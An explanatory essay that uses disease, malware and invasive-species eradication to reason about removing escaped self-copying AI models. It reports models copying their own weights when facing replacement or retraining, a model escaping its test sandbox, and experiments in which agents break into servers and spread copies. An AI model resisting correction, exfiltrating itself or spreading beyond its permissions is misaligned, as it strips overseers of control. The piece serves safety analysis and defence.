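# Eradicating self-propagating threats: what botnets, worms, diseases and invasive species imply for removing escaped AI copies

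## What it means to eradicate something that copies itself

Eradication is the permanent removal of a self-propagating thing from the whole world, so that people can stop defending against it. The term comes from public health, but invasive animals and malicious computer programs are hard to eradicate for the same reason diseases are. They can multiply again from a handful of survivors, so a campaign that removes 99 per cent of them may only delay their return. AI models are computer files, so one could in principle copy itself onto machines outside its owner's control. Whether people could then remove every copy is an open question, and the best place to start answering it is the record of earlier campaigns.

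Smallpox is the standard example of successful eradication. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in 1967, and the last known natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, according to WHO's *Smallpox*. A standard example of failure is Conficker, a program that spreads by itself between Windows computers. It appeared in November 2008, after Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw it exploited. Defenders soon cut its creators off from the infected machines, and the creators abandoned it. Even so, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later. *Would You Still Love Me If I Were a Worm?* (Douglas, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a security firm's software caught another Conficker file, probably on a USB drive that someone had plugged into a client's computer, and quarantined it before it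 could run.

### Worms, botnets and sinkholes

Conficker is a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without a person's help. The engineering association IEEE distinguishes worms from viruses in the strict sense, which must attach themselves to an existing program or file to spread. Worms usually get in through flaws that the software's makers already know about, so IEEE's *Computer worms* treats prompt installation of patches, the corrections that close these flaws, as the main preventive measure. But a patch protects only the machines on which someone installs it, and a third of machines still lacked the one against Conficker in January 2009, some months after its release. A patch also resembles a vaccine more than a cure, because closing the flaw doesn't remove a worm that has already come through it.

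Many worms also add the machines they infect to a botnet, a network of infected machines that an operator can control remotely. NIST's *Botnet* explains that the word combines "robot" and "network". Each machine, or bot, seems to its owner to be working normally, which is part of the definition in IEEE's *Botnet*, but it may be sending spam or helping to flood a website with traffic.

In the simplest design, bots take their orders from a command server, and seizing that server, or the internet address where the bots look for it, disables the network. A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server. Its bots pass commands directly to one another, so removing any one of them achieves very little. Sality, a botnet dating from 2003, worked this way, which CyberScoop notes made it harder to disrupt than botnets with a core server. American and European authorities, working with the security company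 CrowdStrike, did not take control of it from its operator until 2026.

The usual tool in such operations is a sinkhole, a server run by defenders that infected machines connect to instead of the attackers' server. An organisation called Shadowserver runs many of them. Conficker's bots, for example, tried 250 new web addresses every day, and the worm's creators could have reached them by registering any one of those addresses. Defenders worked out how the program generated the list, took legal control of the addresses and set up servers there to receive the bots' connections.

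A sinkhole takes control of the machines away from the operator and gives defenders a rough count of them, but it leaves the program in place. Somebody then has to persuade the owners to remove it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that owners of Sality-infected computers typically did not know their machines belonged to a botnet, and that Shadowserver was working with internet providers to tell them.

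### Degrees of removal

For much of the twentieth century, some health officials used "eradication" to mean the extinction of a germ, while others meant only the end of its transmission in one area. In March 1997 the Dahlem Workshop on the Eradication of Infectious Diseases sorted the possible aims into a hierarchy. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* describes this hierarchy, and the last column of the table gives the software equivalent of each aim.

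| Term | Dahlem definition | Example | Counterpart in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Deliberate efforts reduce a disease to a locally acceptable level; the efforts must continue | Diarrhoeal diseases | Filters and antivirus programs hold everyday malware at a level that people put up with |
| Elimination of disease | Zero cases of the disease in a defined area; the efforts must continue | Neonatal tetanus | Defenders stop an operator from using the infected machines in one country, but the program stays on them |
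| Elimination of infection | Zero infections with the agent in a defined area; measures against its return must continue | Measles, poliomyelitis | A company clears a worm from all its machines and goes on scanning whatever people plug in |
| Eradication | Permanent reduction to zero infections worldwide; no further measures needed | Smallpox | The program runs nowhere, and nobody has to guard against it |
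| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | None | Nobody holds even a stored copy |

Eliminating the harm a threat causes does not require eliminating the threat itself. The bacterium that causes tetanus lives in soil, and a country can have no tetanus in newborns while its soil is full of the bacterium. Similarly, police can truthfully announce that they have dismantled a botnet when sinkholing has stopped the crime but the botnet's program is still on hundreds of thousands of computers. The distinction may be less reassuring with a self-copying AI, because a copy that can act without instructions has no operator to be cut off from.

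Elimination also always refers to a particular place. According to the *Post-Conference Small Group Report*, from a June 1998 meeting in Atlanta, health workers had long taken "elimination" to imply a less than global result that requires continued measures, and "eradication" to imply a global result that requires none. On the internet, the closest equivalent to a region is a network whose boundary somebody polices. In these terms, the USB drive of August 2026 was an imported case, because it reached a defended network from outside while the defences were still on.

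Even smallpox doesn't meet the standard in the last row. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold live virus, and WHO inspectors visited the American one in spring 2026. Worms are much further from meeting it, because security researchers keep samples of old ones for study, and reviving a stored program takes far less skill than reviving a stored virus.

The Dahlem term "control" is confusing when applied to escaped AI copies, because AI researchers usually use it to mean restraining a model that may be working against its developers. "Suppression" is the clearer word for holding a population of copies at a tolerable level indefinitely, without aiming for zero.

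### Loose copies of an AI model

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a file of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Running it to produce output, called inference, takes memory and processing power, and larger models need more of both. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the output. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

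An AI copy here means a running instance of a model that is outside its owner's control and can set up further instances. To do so, it would have to gain the use of another machine, get the weights onto it and start inference there. If a model did this repeatedly on other people's machines without their consent, could those people and their governments remove every copy?

The Dahlem hierarchy distinguishes elimination, eradication and extinction, and the removal of an escaped AI could meet one of these standards without meeting the others. A cloud company that cleared every copy from its own data centres would have achieved elimination, but would have to keep watching for new arrivals. Eradication would require that no copy was running anywhere and that monitoring could stop. Extinction would also require the developer to delete its own weights, which it might not want to do and which would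 add little if its servers were secure.

Open-weight models do not fit the scheme well. Even if people shut down every loose copy of one, an unknown number of strangers would still have the file, and any of them could run it again, so the condition that measures can stop would not hold. The remaining smallpox virus, by contrast, is kept in two known buildings that inspectors can visit. Stored weights are a source from which a population could return, but they are not themselves a population, because a file does nothing until someone runs it. Most people who download a model have no interest in letting it loose.

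### The one-try argument

The answer bears on one of the best-known arguments for expecting disaster from advanced AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that people have to align such systems (roughly, build them so that they do not act against human beings) on the "first critical try". He reasons that an unaligned system above some level of capability would kill everyone once it was running. Developers can experiment and make mistakes below that level, but what they learn may not carry over, because some problems appear only in stronger systems. For example, a stronger system might behave well to deceive the people testing it. The first system above that level would therefore be the first real test of the alignment method, and if the method failed, nobody would be left to improve it.

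Yudkowsky grants in *AGI Ruin* that ordinary human science could solve the alignment problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He argues that "practically all of the real lethality comes from" the need to succeed on the first try.

One of the systems Yudkowsky places above the line gets onto the internet without permission and builds a more intelligent successor on the machines it can hack. After it breaks in and before it has built the successor, it is a population of programs on other people's computers, which is at least the kind of thing people know how to attack. If they could reliably remove it during that time, the failure might be expensive and frightening, but developers would get to try again, knowing more than before.

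This would weaken the argument without refuting it. Yudkowsky could rightly reply that a failure people can undo was never the critical one, so being able to remove escaped copies only raises the capability level at which a failure becomes critical. But that level matters a good deal, because the higher it is, the more capable the systems whose failures developers can survive, and the smaller the jump in capability from the last survivable test to the first deadly one.

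Removal would not help in the fastest scenarios. Yudkowsky also imagines a system that has microscopic machines built, lets them spread through the atmosphere and kills everyone within the same second, leaving nobody to begin a removal campaign. Removing one escaped model also would not prevent another developer from losing control of the next. *AGI Ruin* assumes that five more actors will gain the power to destroy the world within two years of the first.

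If people could not remove escaped copies, a model too weak to threaten anyone when it escaped would still be loose years later, perhaps on better hardware. The irreversible mistake could then come well before anyone builds a system able to overpower humanity. But people can sometimes live with something they cannot remove. Nobody has eradicated the Conficker worm, and most computer users have never had to think about it.

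### "Just unplug it" and "we never got rid of malware either"

People who meet the question for the first time tend to answer it at once, in one of two opposite ways.

The first answer is that an AI copy is a process on a physical machine and stops when the power is cut. The machine is in some country, has an owner and uses electricity that somebody pays for. In this respect people are better placed against software than they were against smallpox, because a computer can be switched off and restored from a backup, and there was no such remedy for an infected person. Large models are also easy to spot. The weights of the biggest take up hundreds of gigabytes, compared with less than one megabyte for Conficker, and they run at a useful speed only on expensive processors, many of which are in the data centres of a few companies. On this view, copies may run on many machines, but each machine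 has an owner who can switch it off and has good reason to, and there is no equivalent of the jungle or the soil where a copy could survive untended.

The second answer relies on what has happened so far. In 2019 police seized the infrastructure of Retadup, a worm that spreads on USB drives, and 850,000 computers were cleaned, according to the headline of Antipov's *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* (2026). In November 2026 Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) reported that the worm was circulating again, carrying a new piece of malware. NCSC Ireland, the national cyber security agency, sends network owners the addresses of machines that have tried to contact a sinkhole. Its *Sinkhole HTTP Events Report* lists the infections these notices cover, including Avalanche, which authorities in thirty countries took down in 2016, and Necurs, which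 Microsoft and its partners took down in 2020.

None of these programs could think. An AI copy might notice the campaign against it, change its methods, pay for new machines with stolen money, or persuade someone to restart it. The argument is that if people cannot eradicate programs that don't think, they have little hope of eradicating one that can plan.

The malware record is weaker evidence against eradication than it looks, because so few people were trying to remove every infection. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers thought the neutralised Conficker botnet was too minor a threat to be worth cleaning up. Its survival is good evidence of what happens when the remaining infections do little visible harm and cleanup is left to owners who don't know they have a problem, but not of what a determined campaign could do with government backing and a frightened public.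 The argument that escaped AI copies could simply be unplugged is about as weak, because someone would have to know which machines to switch off and get their owners, or the owners' governments, to agree.

So each answer depends on particular facts. "Just unplug it" is right if searchers can find every copy, copies cannot run for long on unmonitored hardware, everyone whose cooperation matters will cooperate, and no one restarts the model from a stored file. The comparison with malware is right if AI copies can run on the sort of neglected computers where Conficker persisted, or if they can adapt faster than defenders do. One can examine each condition separately, and some may hold for one model but not another.

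The Dahlem participants took a similar approach to diseases. Dowdle gives three main indicators that a disease could be eradicated: an intervention that interrupts transmission, a practical test that detects any infection capable of spreading, and the absence of a reservoir outside humans. Dowdle adds that a disease that looks ineradicable today may become eradicable once researchers find a better tool. With AI, the reverse can also happen, and a threat that is eradicable today may stop being so, because the models improve as well as the tools.

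## Experiments in which AI models copied themselves

Since May 2026, three research groups have built small populations of self-copying AI programs to find out which machines could run escaped copies and how the copies would spread between them. One population ran on rented data-centre servers, another in a simulated company network, and the third on imitations of the cheap Android boxes that people attach to their televisions.

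Earlier experiments either gave the model control of the new machine from the start or tested the steps of copying one at a time.

### The first tests

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, worked with AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them run commands on a computer. They gave each agent direct access to the machine it was supposed to copy itself to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model that anyone could download, succeeded in 70 per cent of these attempts. Nobody had yet shown that the model could gain access to a machine on its own.

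In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven leading models on the steps separately. Its test suite, RepliBench, has four parts: obtaining computing resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them elsewhere, and keeping access to the new machine. The models were good at dealing with cloud computing companies but poor at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but no model could do everything. AISI cautioned that even a model that passed every part might fail to combine them.

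Developers now give less weight to autonomous replication as a warning sign than they once did. Anthropic's safety policy at first listed it as a threshold for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it cannot delay a model's release. Meanwhile, AISI's measure of this ability, which Air and colleagues cite, rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

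### Palisade's chain of four machines

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, California, reported an experiment that combined the steps. They told an agent to break into a particular server and set up a full working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets it act, and gave the agent no further help. They carried out more than a thousand runs and counted a run as successful only if the new copy answered when queried.

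The most successful open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33 per cent. (The "27B" stands for 27 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights.) This excludes 11 runs in which the model refused the task. Including them lowers the rate to 27 per cent. Refusals make a bigger difference for the larger Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in 19 per cent of the runs where it cooperated but only 7 per cent of all runs.

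Palisade also tested Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. These models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on company servers, so Palisade had them install the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did this in 81 per cent of runs, up from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The 81 per cent is the rate at which Opus 4.6 installed a model that is much worse at the task, not a rate of self-copying. A population started this way would consist of Qwen models and would grow only as fast as Qwen could copy itself.

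The table gives the number of runs that reached each stage, leaving out refusals.

| Model | Runs | Took full control of the server | Found the weights | Started the inference software | New copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 35 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
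| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 9 |

All three Claude models took over nearly every server, so breaking into these particular targets was not what limited them. Opus 4 failed at moving a very large file and getting unfamiliar software to run, the steps most like ordinary system administration. Opus 4.6 could usually complete them. Defenders therefore can't count on models failing at these steps for long.

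A population also needs copies that can make further copies. Palisade saved the state of a server on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself and used it as the starting point for an attack on a second server, then did the same for a third. The success rate was 9 per cent at the second server and 6 per cent at the third. If every copy had only one attempt, about one lineage in a thousand would succeed at all three servers. An escaped copy could try again, though, and the main drawbacks of a failed attempt would be lost time and the risk of detection.

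In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from machine to machine in one uninterrupted chain. The researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started the model on the first with a single instruction. It broke into the second machine, moved its own weights there, started a new copy and passed on the instruction. The new copy did the same to the third machine, and the next one to the fourth, exploiting a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment. One successful chain doesn't establish how often such chains succeed. The researchers had also set up each machine so that the copy on it could reach the next target under a name the copy already knew.

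Although nobody had suggested it, some agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, instead of transferring them from the first machine. Blocking large transfers between infected machines would therefore not necessarily stop an open-weight model from spreading.

### How soft the targets were

Palisade wrote the applications that its agents attacked. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as software that detects intruders. Each also stored login details for the whole machine where an intruder could reach them through the website, which Air and colleagues concede is rare in real applications. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes a Guardian interview in which Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly thought the work valuable but expected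 it to look far less frightening in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that a model could move around unnoticed, because hundreds of gigabytes of traffic would look suspicious on a monitored network. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues point out that firms working with AI move files of this size all the time. They add that a copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. That comparison somewhat overstates the intruder's advantage, since the ten days cover intrusions of every kind, and few of them involve a sudden 119-gigabyte transfer followed by heavy use of an expensive processor. However, this activity would look most normal at the firms that own suitable processors.

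The most important limitation for removal is that each target had to have a data-centre GPU, the type of chip people usually use to run large models. Only a small fraction of the servers exposed to the internet have one. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with a suitable chip is probably the main obstacle to such spread outside the laboratory. A population confined to those servers would be fairly small and would run on valuable machines whose owners have reason to look after them.

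Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and a co-author of the paper, went much further, telling The Guardian that the world is fast approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiment is poor evidence for that, because it measured how quickly copies can appear when nobody is trying to shut them down.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

A month after Palisade's report, a team mostly from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute described a worm that spread through a more varied network. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built the worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. In each of 15 runs, they released it in an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, which included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and left it alone for seven days. On average, the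 worm gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest line of descent was seven generations, and the average run reached about five.

Earlier worms carried a fixed set of methods for breaking in. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months, and patched machines were safe from it. The Toronto worm examines each machine, works out an approach and tries a different one if the first fails, so patching any one flaw would close only one of its routes. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended, by reading the published security notices while it ran.

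Patching could still help against such a worm. Guan and colleagues had planted a common flaw in each machine, so every machine had an opening for the worm to find. The experiment shows that one program can find many different openings, and real company networks often have plenty. But a network whose owner closes them promptly would presumably lose fewer than 62 per cent of its machines.

Most descriptions of the result omit that only some of the infected machines ran the model. When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it set up a copy of the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the rest of its software, which sent requests to a GPU machine whenever it needed the model. The weaker machines extended the worm's reach but depended on the stronger ones, so defenders who shut down every GPU machine would leave the others unable to plan anything new. Guan and colleagues correctly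 emphasise that no single machine was indispensable. How much this dependence would help defenders would vary with the number of GPU machines and whether defenders could identify them.

The model also had a lot of help from the researchers. Models of this size tend to repeat failed attacks, lose track of what they have discovered and write faulty code, so the researchers used software that breaks the work into stages, records findings and supplies technical information the model lacks. Previous evaluations had rated such small models as little threat, but Guan and colleagues suspect that those evaluations gave the models too little information. If so, tests of a model on its own may underestimate what a skilled person could build with it.

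Guan and colleagues have withheld this software and restrict access to the worm. They also chose not to make the worm stealthy, but a criminal would not show the same restraint.

### Fifteen television boxes

Both of these populations needed GPUs somewhere. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, asked whether a population could do without them. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reports several experiments, each on a different part of the question.

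One experiment tested whether cheap hardware could run a useful model at all. The experimenters bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. Each box has 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the model they used, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model into pieces and ran one on each box. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word, so a 300-word answer would take roughly a quarter of an hour. The model did not spread itself across the boxes.

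In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman report, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on 8 of 9 types of unfamiliar hardware. The Chinese news report 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) identifies the model as Qwen3.5-9B and adds that it was installing a different model, Llama 3.1-8B, on machines that ranged from a Mac to a small hobbyist board. Nolan's Fortune article *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) reports that when small models could leave notes for later copies, their success rate at this task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones. A population of AI copies could therefore get better at spreading without any change to its weights, whereas later copies of an ordinary worm carry no more information than the first.

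The experiment that attracted the most attention covered the full cycle. Zhou and Freeman put eight cloud machines behind a firewall, set them up to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one. The worm had to find the others, move its files to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, directed the worm to all eight machines in four of five trials, and Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reports that it reached seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle. Those with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence, the problem AISI had warned about a year earlier.

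GLM-5.2 was too big for the emulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and spread a model with 8 billion parameters rather than copies of itself. This population was structured more like a traditional botnet than like the independent copies in Palisade's chain, and seizing that one server would have stopped its growth.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Such a model might be able to direct the spread from the infected devices themselves. They expect a population of copies spreading this way to double only every few days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. The doubling time is a projection, since they did not let anything spread among real household devices.

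*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives a sense of what fits on a single cheap device today. Saxton put a model with one billion parameters on a home computer that has as much memory as one of Anthropic's television boxes, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model followed the rules, but then switched on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. This was one evening's tinkering with one very small model, but a model like that is a long way from being able to direct a worm. To run anything much larger, groups of television boxes would have to keep working together, and the owner of any box might unplug it at any time.

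### Kurtzer's objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that Anthropic's experiments contained no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. According to Nolan, his reasons were that the researchers launched the AI programs with their own testing software and explicitly instructed them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," Kurtzer wrote, and added that it still had not demonstrated what the headline claimed. The Dispute Index records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

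Kurtzer is largely right about the facts of the eight-machine test, and Anthropic admits most of them in its post. Zhou and Freeman describe the result as an upper bound on how well the worm would do against real devices, because the test devices required no login. The test did not include a break-in, and the model in charge did not copy itself.

But the first two objections apply only to this experiment. Palisade's agents had to break in, and the Qwen models among them copied their own weights. The Toronto worm broke into machines of many kinds. Unprotected devices also exist outside the laboratory. 华尔街见闻 mentions a botnet called Kimwolf that at its peak had infected more than two million devices, most of them cheap Android boxes and home routers.

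Nobody has yet built a system in which a small model can break into cheap devices, run on them and keep spreading from them without relying on a larger machine. Published experiments include most of the necessary parts, and Zhou and Freeman may be right that the combination is months away. But every population of copies that researchers have produced relied on at least one machine whose loss someone would notice.

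### Ability and inclination

Kurtzer's third objection, about agency, applies to all three groups, because in each case people set up a program to spread, and it did. Air and colleagues state that they measured whether a model can copy itself if it tries, not whether it would try.

The evidence on whether models would copy themselves is mixed. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a cluster of machines and put them under pressure to keep a service running. More than half of the models attempted to copy themselves. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when they learned they were about to be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents which indicated that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then took its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials,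 against 0.5 per cent in the comparison group. In all of these experiments, the researchers had set up a situation that gave the model a reason to copy itself. AISI has seen no attempts in the absence of such a situation, even as the models it tests have become far more able to copy themselves successfully.

Air and colleagues conclude that current models may have no lasting motive to replicate. They worry this could change as developers train models to pursue long tasks without supervision, because a system is more likely to finish almost any long task if it stays on and has more machines to use.

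Some current models are reluctant to copy themselves. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 per cent of the time at the first server and 78 per cent of the time at the third, often objecting that the access was unauthorised. A copy that refuses to make another copy adds nothing to the population, so refusals on this scale would slow its growth. But they are a weak protection, because they were inconsistent, a change of wording could get round them, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model not to refuse.

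A person can also tell a model to copy itself when the model has no inclination to do so. In Palisade's four-machine chain, each copy passed the original instruction to the next, so the copying would have continued after the person who gave the instruction lost interest, much as Conficker kept spreading after its creators abandoned it. Deliberate release is easier than escape. To escape, a leading company's model would first have to get its weights off the company's servers and then find machines powerful enough to run them, while a criminal can start with an open-weight model and a rented GPU. The experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about human attackers than about AI systems that move around the internet on their own.

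None of the three groups let its population out. Zhou and Freeman, quoted by Saxton, wrote in October 2026, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Air and colleagues do mention a more limited real escape, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found and exploited genuine flaws to get out of its closed test environment. It did not take its weights with it, so nobody had to hunt for copies to stop it.

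## The arithmetic of driving a population to zero

A self-copying population shrinks only while its members disappear faster than they multiply. Epidemiologists describe this with the reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that one infection produces. If R is 2, ten cases lead to twenty and then forty, while if R is 0.5, ten cases lead to five and the outbreak soon dies out. An eradication campaign therefore has to get R below 1 and keep it there until no cases are left, but it doesn't have to prevent every transmission.

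### Vaccines, patches and reaction times

Vaccination reduces the number of people a germ can infect, so each case infects fewer others. Suppose one case would infect R others if nobody were immune. If a fraction p of the population is immune and people mix at random, immunity prevents that fraction of the infections, and each case infects only R(1 − p) others. This is less than 1 if p is greater than 1 − 1/R.

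Textbook estimates of R are around 5 for smallpox and 12 to 18 for measles. Smallpox therefore dies out once more than 80 per cent of people are immune, while measles, if R is 15, dies out only above 93 per cent. In practice, vaccination campaigns have to reach more people than this, because vaccines fail in some people and the unvaccinated tend to live near one another.

Patches protect computers in the same way against a worm that depends on a single flaw. Defenders can also lower R by cutting infected machines off before they pass the worm on. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated this for Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 web servers in July 2001. In the simulation, each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion. Vulnerable machines held 360,000 of those addresses, so each infected machine found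 a new victim about every 20 minutes. Blocking infected machines one by one contained the worm only if everyone blocked each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. R equals 1 at that limit, since a machine blocked after 15 minutes infects 0.75 others on average and one blocked after 30 minutes infects 1.5.

Filtering out the worm's code gave defenders two hours to react instead of 20 minutes, because they could block every infected machine at once with one description of the code. Moore and colleagues point out that filtering is no better than blocking machines individually if every copy of the worm looks different. The Toronto group's AI worm, which devises a separate attack for each machine, may be closer to that case than Code Red was.

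### Spawning against takedown

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, apply the same condition to AI. They discuss agents that earn money online, keep it in cryptocurrency and rent servers on which to start further copies of themselves. A line of such agents persists, they write, when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which the agents bring new copies online, and λ_takedown is the rate at which people shut copies down. If both are rates per copy, R is λ_spawn divided by λ_takedown. Qu and colleagues don't estimate either rate, so somebody would have to measure them to know whether the inequality holds.

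Invented numbers can still show how such a campaign would go. Suppose there are 100,000 copies, which double every 5 days if left alone. That is a growth rate of 0.139 a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 5). Defenders remove copies at a rate of 0.2 a day, so the average copy runs for five days before someone shuts it down. R is then 0.139/0.2, or about 0.69, and the number of copies after t days is

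N(t) = 100,000 × e^(−(0.2 − 0.139)t)

The population falls to about one copy after some 188 days. The defenders reduce it by 99 per cent, to 1,000 copies, by day 75, but need another 113 days to finish. The length of the campaign depends heavily on the gap between the removal rate and the growth rate. At a removal rate of 0.4 a day it would take 44 days, at 0.15 it would take nearly three years, and at anything below 0.139 the population would grow.

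Now suppose that 1 per cent of the copies are in places the defenders never reach, and that these copies can spread to other such places. The 1,000 hidden copies would grow to 100,000 in about 33 days. The campaign would seem to be succeeding for the first 19 days, as the total fell to about 45,000, but after that the hidden copies would increase faster than the others declined.

If the hiding places have room for only those 1,000 copies, their offspring land on machines that defenders can reach, and the total settles at about 3,300. The defenders would then only be suppressing the population. They would have to remove about 450 copies a day indefinitely, and the population would start growing again if they stopped.

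Some of the defences in *Internet Quarantine* also failed because of a small gap. Filters at the hundred best-connected internet providers left only 0.3 per cent of paths between networks open, but a worm ten times as fast as Code Red still reached at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines, however quickly the filters started working.

The calculation is much simpler than a real campaign because it treats all copies as alike and both rates as constant. In reality, copying would slow as vulnerable machines ran out, and removal would probably slow as the remaining copies became harder to find. The surviving copies would tend to be the ones best at avoiding removal, and capable ones might change their behaviour on purpose.

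The formula also gives only an average, which is misleading when few copies are left. If each copy multiplies or disappears at random, independently of the others, the probability that none is left on day 188 is about 74 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure, defenders would have to keep going until about day 243.

### Bomford and O'Brien's six conditions

People who remove invasive animals have turned this arithmetic into a checklist. Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien, two Australian government scientists, published it in 1995, and Veitch and Clout (2002), in *Turning the Tide*, call its conditions well accepted. A companion paper, Bomford and O'Brien's *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, explains all six:

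1. Removal outpaces increase at every population density.
2. No animals arrive from outside.
3. Every animal that can reproduce is at risk of removal.
4. Searchers can detect the animals when few are left.
5. Eradication is worth more than continuing control, after discounting benefits that lie far in the future.
6. Social and political conditions allow it.

A campaign must meet all of conditions 1 to 3 to succeed. Conditions 4 to 6 help decide whether eradication is better than controlling the pest forever. Bomford and O'Brien use "eradication" for complete removal from a defined area, which is "elimination" in the Dahlem terms.

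Condition 1 is hard to meet because it must hold at every population density. Finding each animal costs more as numbers fall, and the survivors often breed faster because they have more to eat. Feral pig populations that hunters have reduced can grow by 86 per cent a year, and goat populations by 75 per cent. To stop the pigs from increasing, hunters have to kill 46 per cent of them every year, which is 1 − 1/1.86, the same formula as for vaccination. Removing the goats from Raoul Island in New Zealand took 12 years, during which the vegetation recovered and the remaining goats doubled their birth rate and learned to avoid hunters and dogs.

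Panetta and Timmins's *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* treats the same condition as fundamental for weeds. The condition matters less when one operation can kill the whole population. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, notes that dropping poison bait from the air once can be enough to remove rodents, and then there are no survivors to breed between rounds. Shutting down every AI copy at the same moment would likewise leave none to replicate, but defenders would have to know where all the copies were.

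A very sparse animal population sometimes dies out on its own, partly because the survivors cannot find mates. Defenders cannot expect this with software, because a single copy can start a new population.

California had 27 successful programmes against insect species, but 15 of them were against the oriental fruit fly, which kept coming back because condition 2 failed. Bomford and O'Brien also count releases from captivity as immigration. They think it is probably impossible to eradicate feral cats in any region where people keep cats as pets, and they report that recreational hunters are believed to have released goats to hunt. If the population of AI copies is worldwide, no others can arrive from outside it, but anyone who has downloaded the weights could start the population again, much as pet cats could restart a feral one.

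If a campaign uses only traps, one animal that has learned to avoid them is enough to break condition 3. Possum hunters on New Zealand's Kapiti Island combined traps, poison and trained dogs, so a possum that escaped one method was still exposed to another. In the calculation above, the hidden 1 per cent breaks this condition, and removing the other 99 per cent faster would not help.

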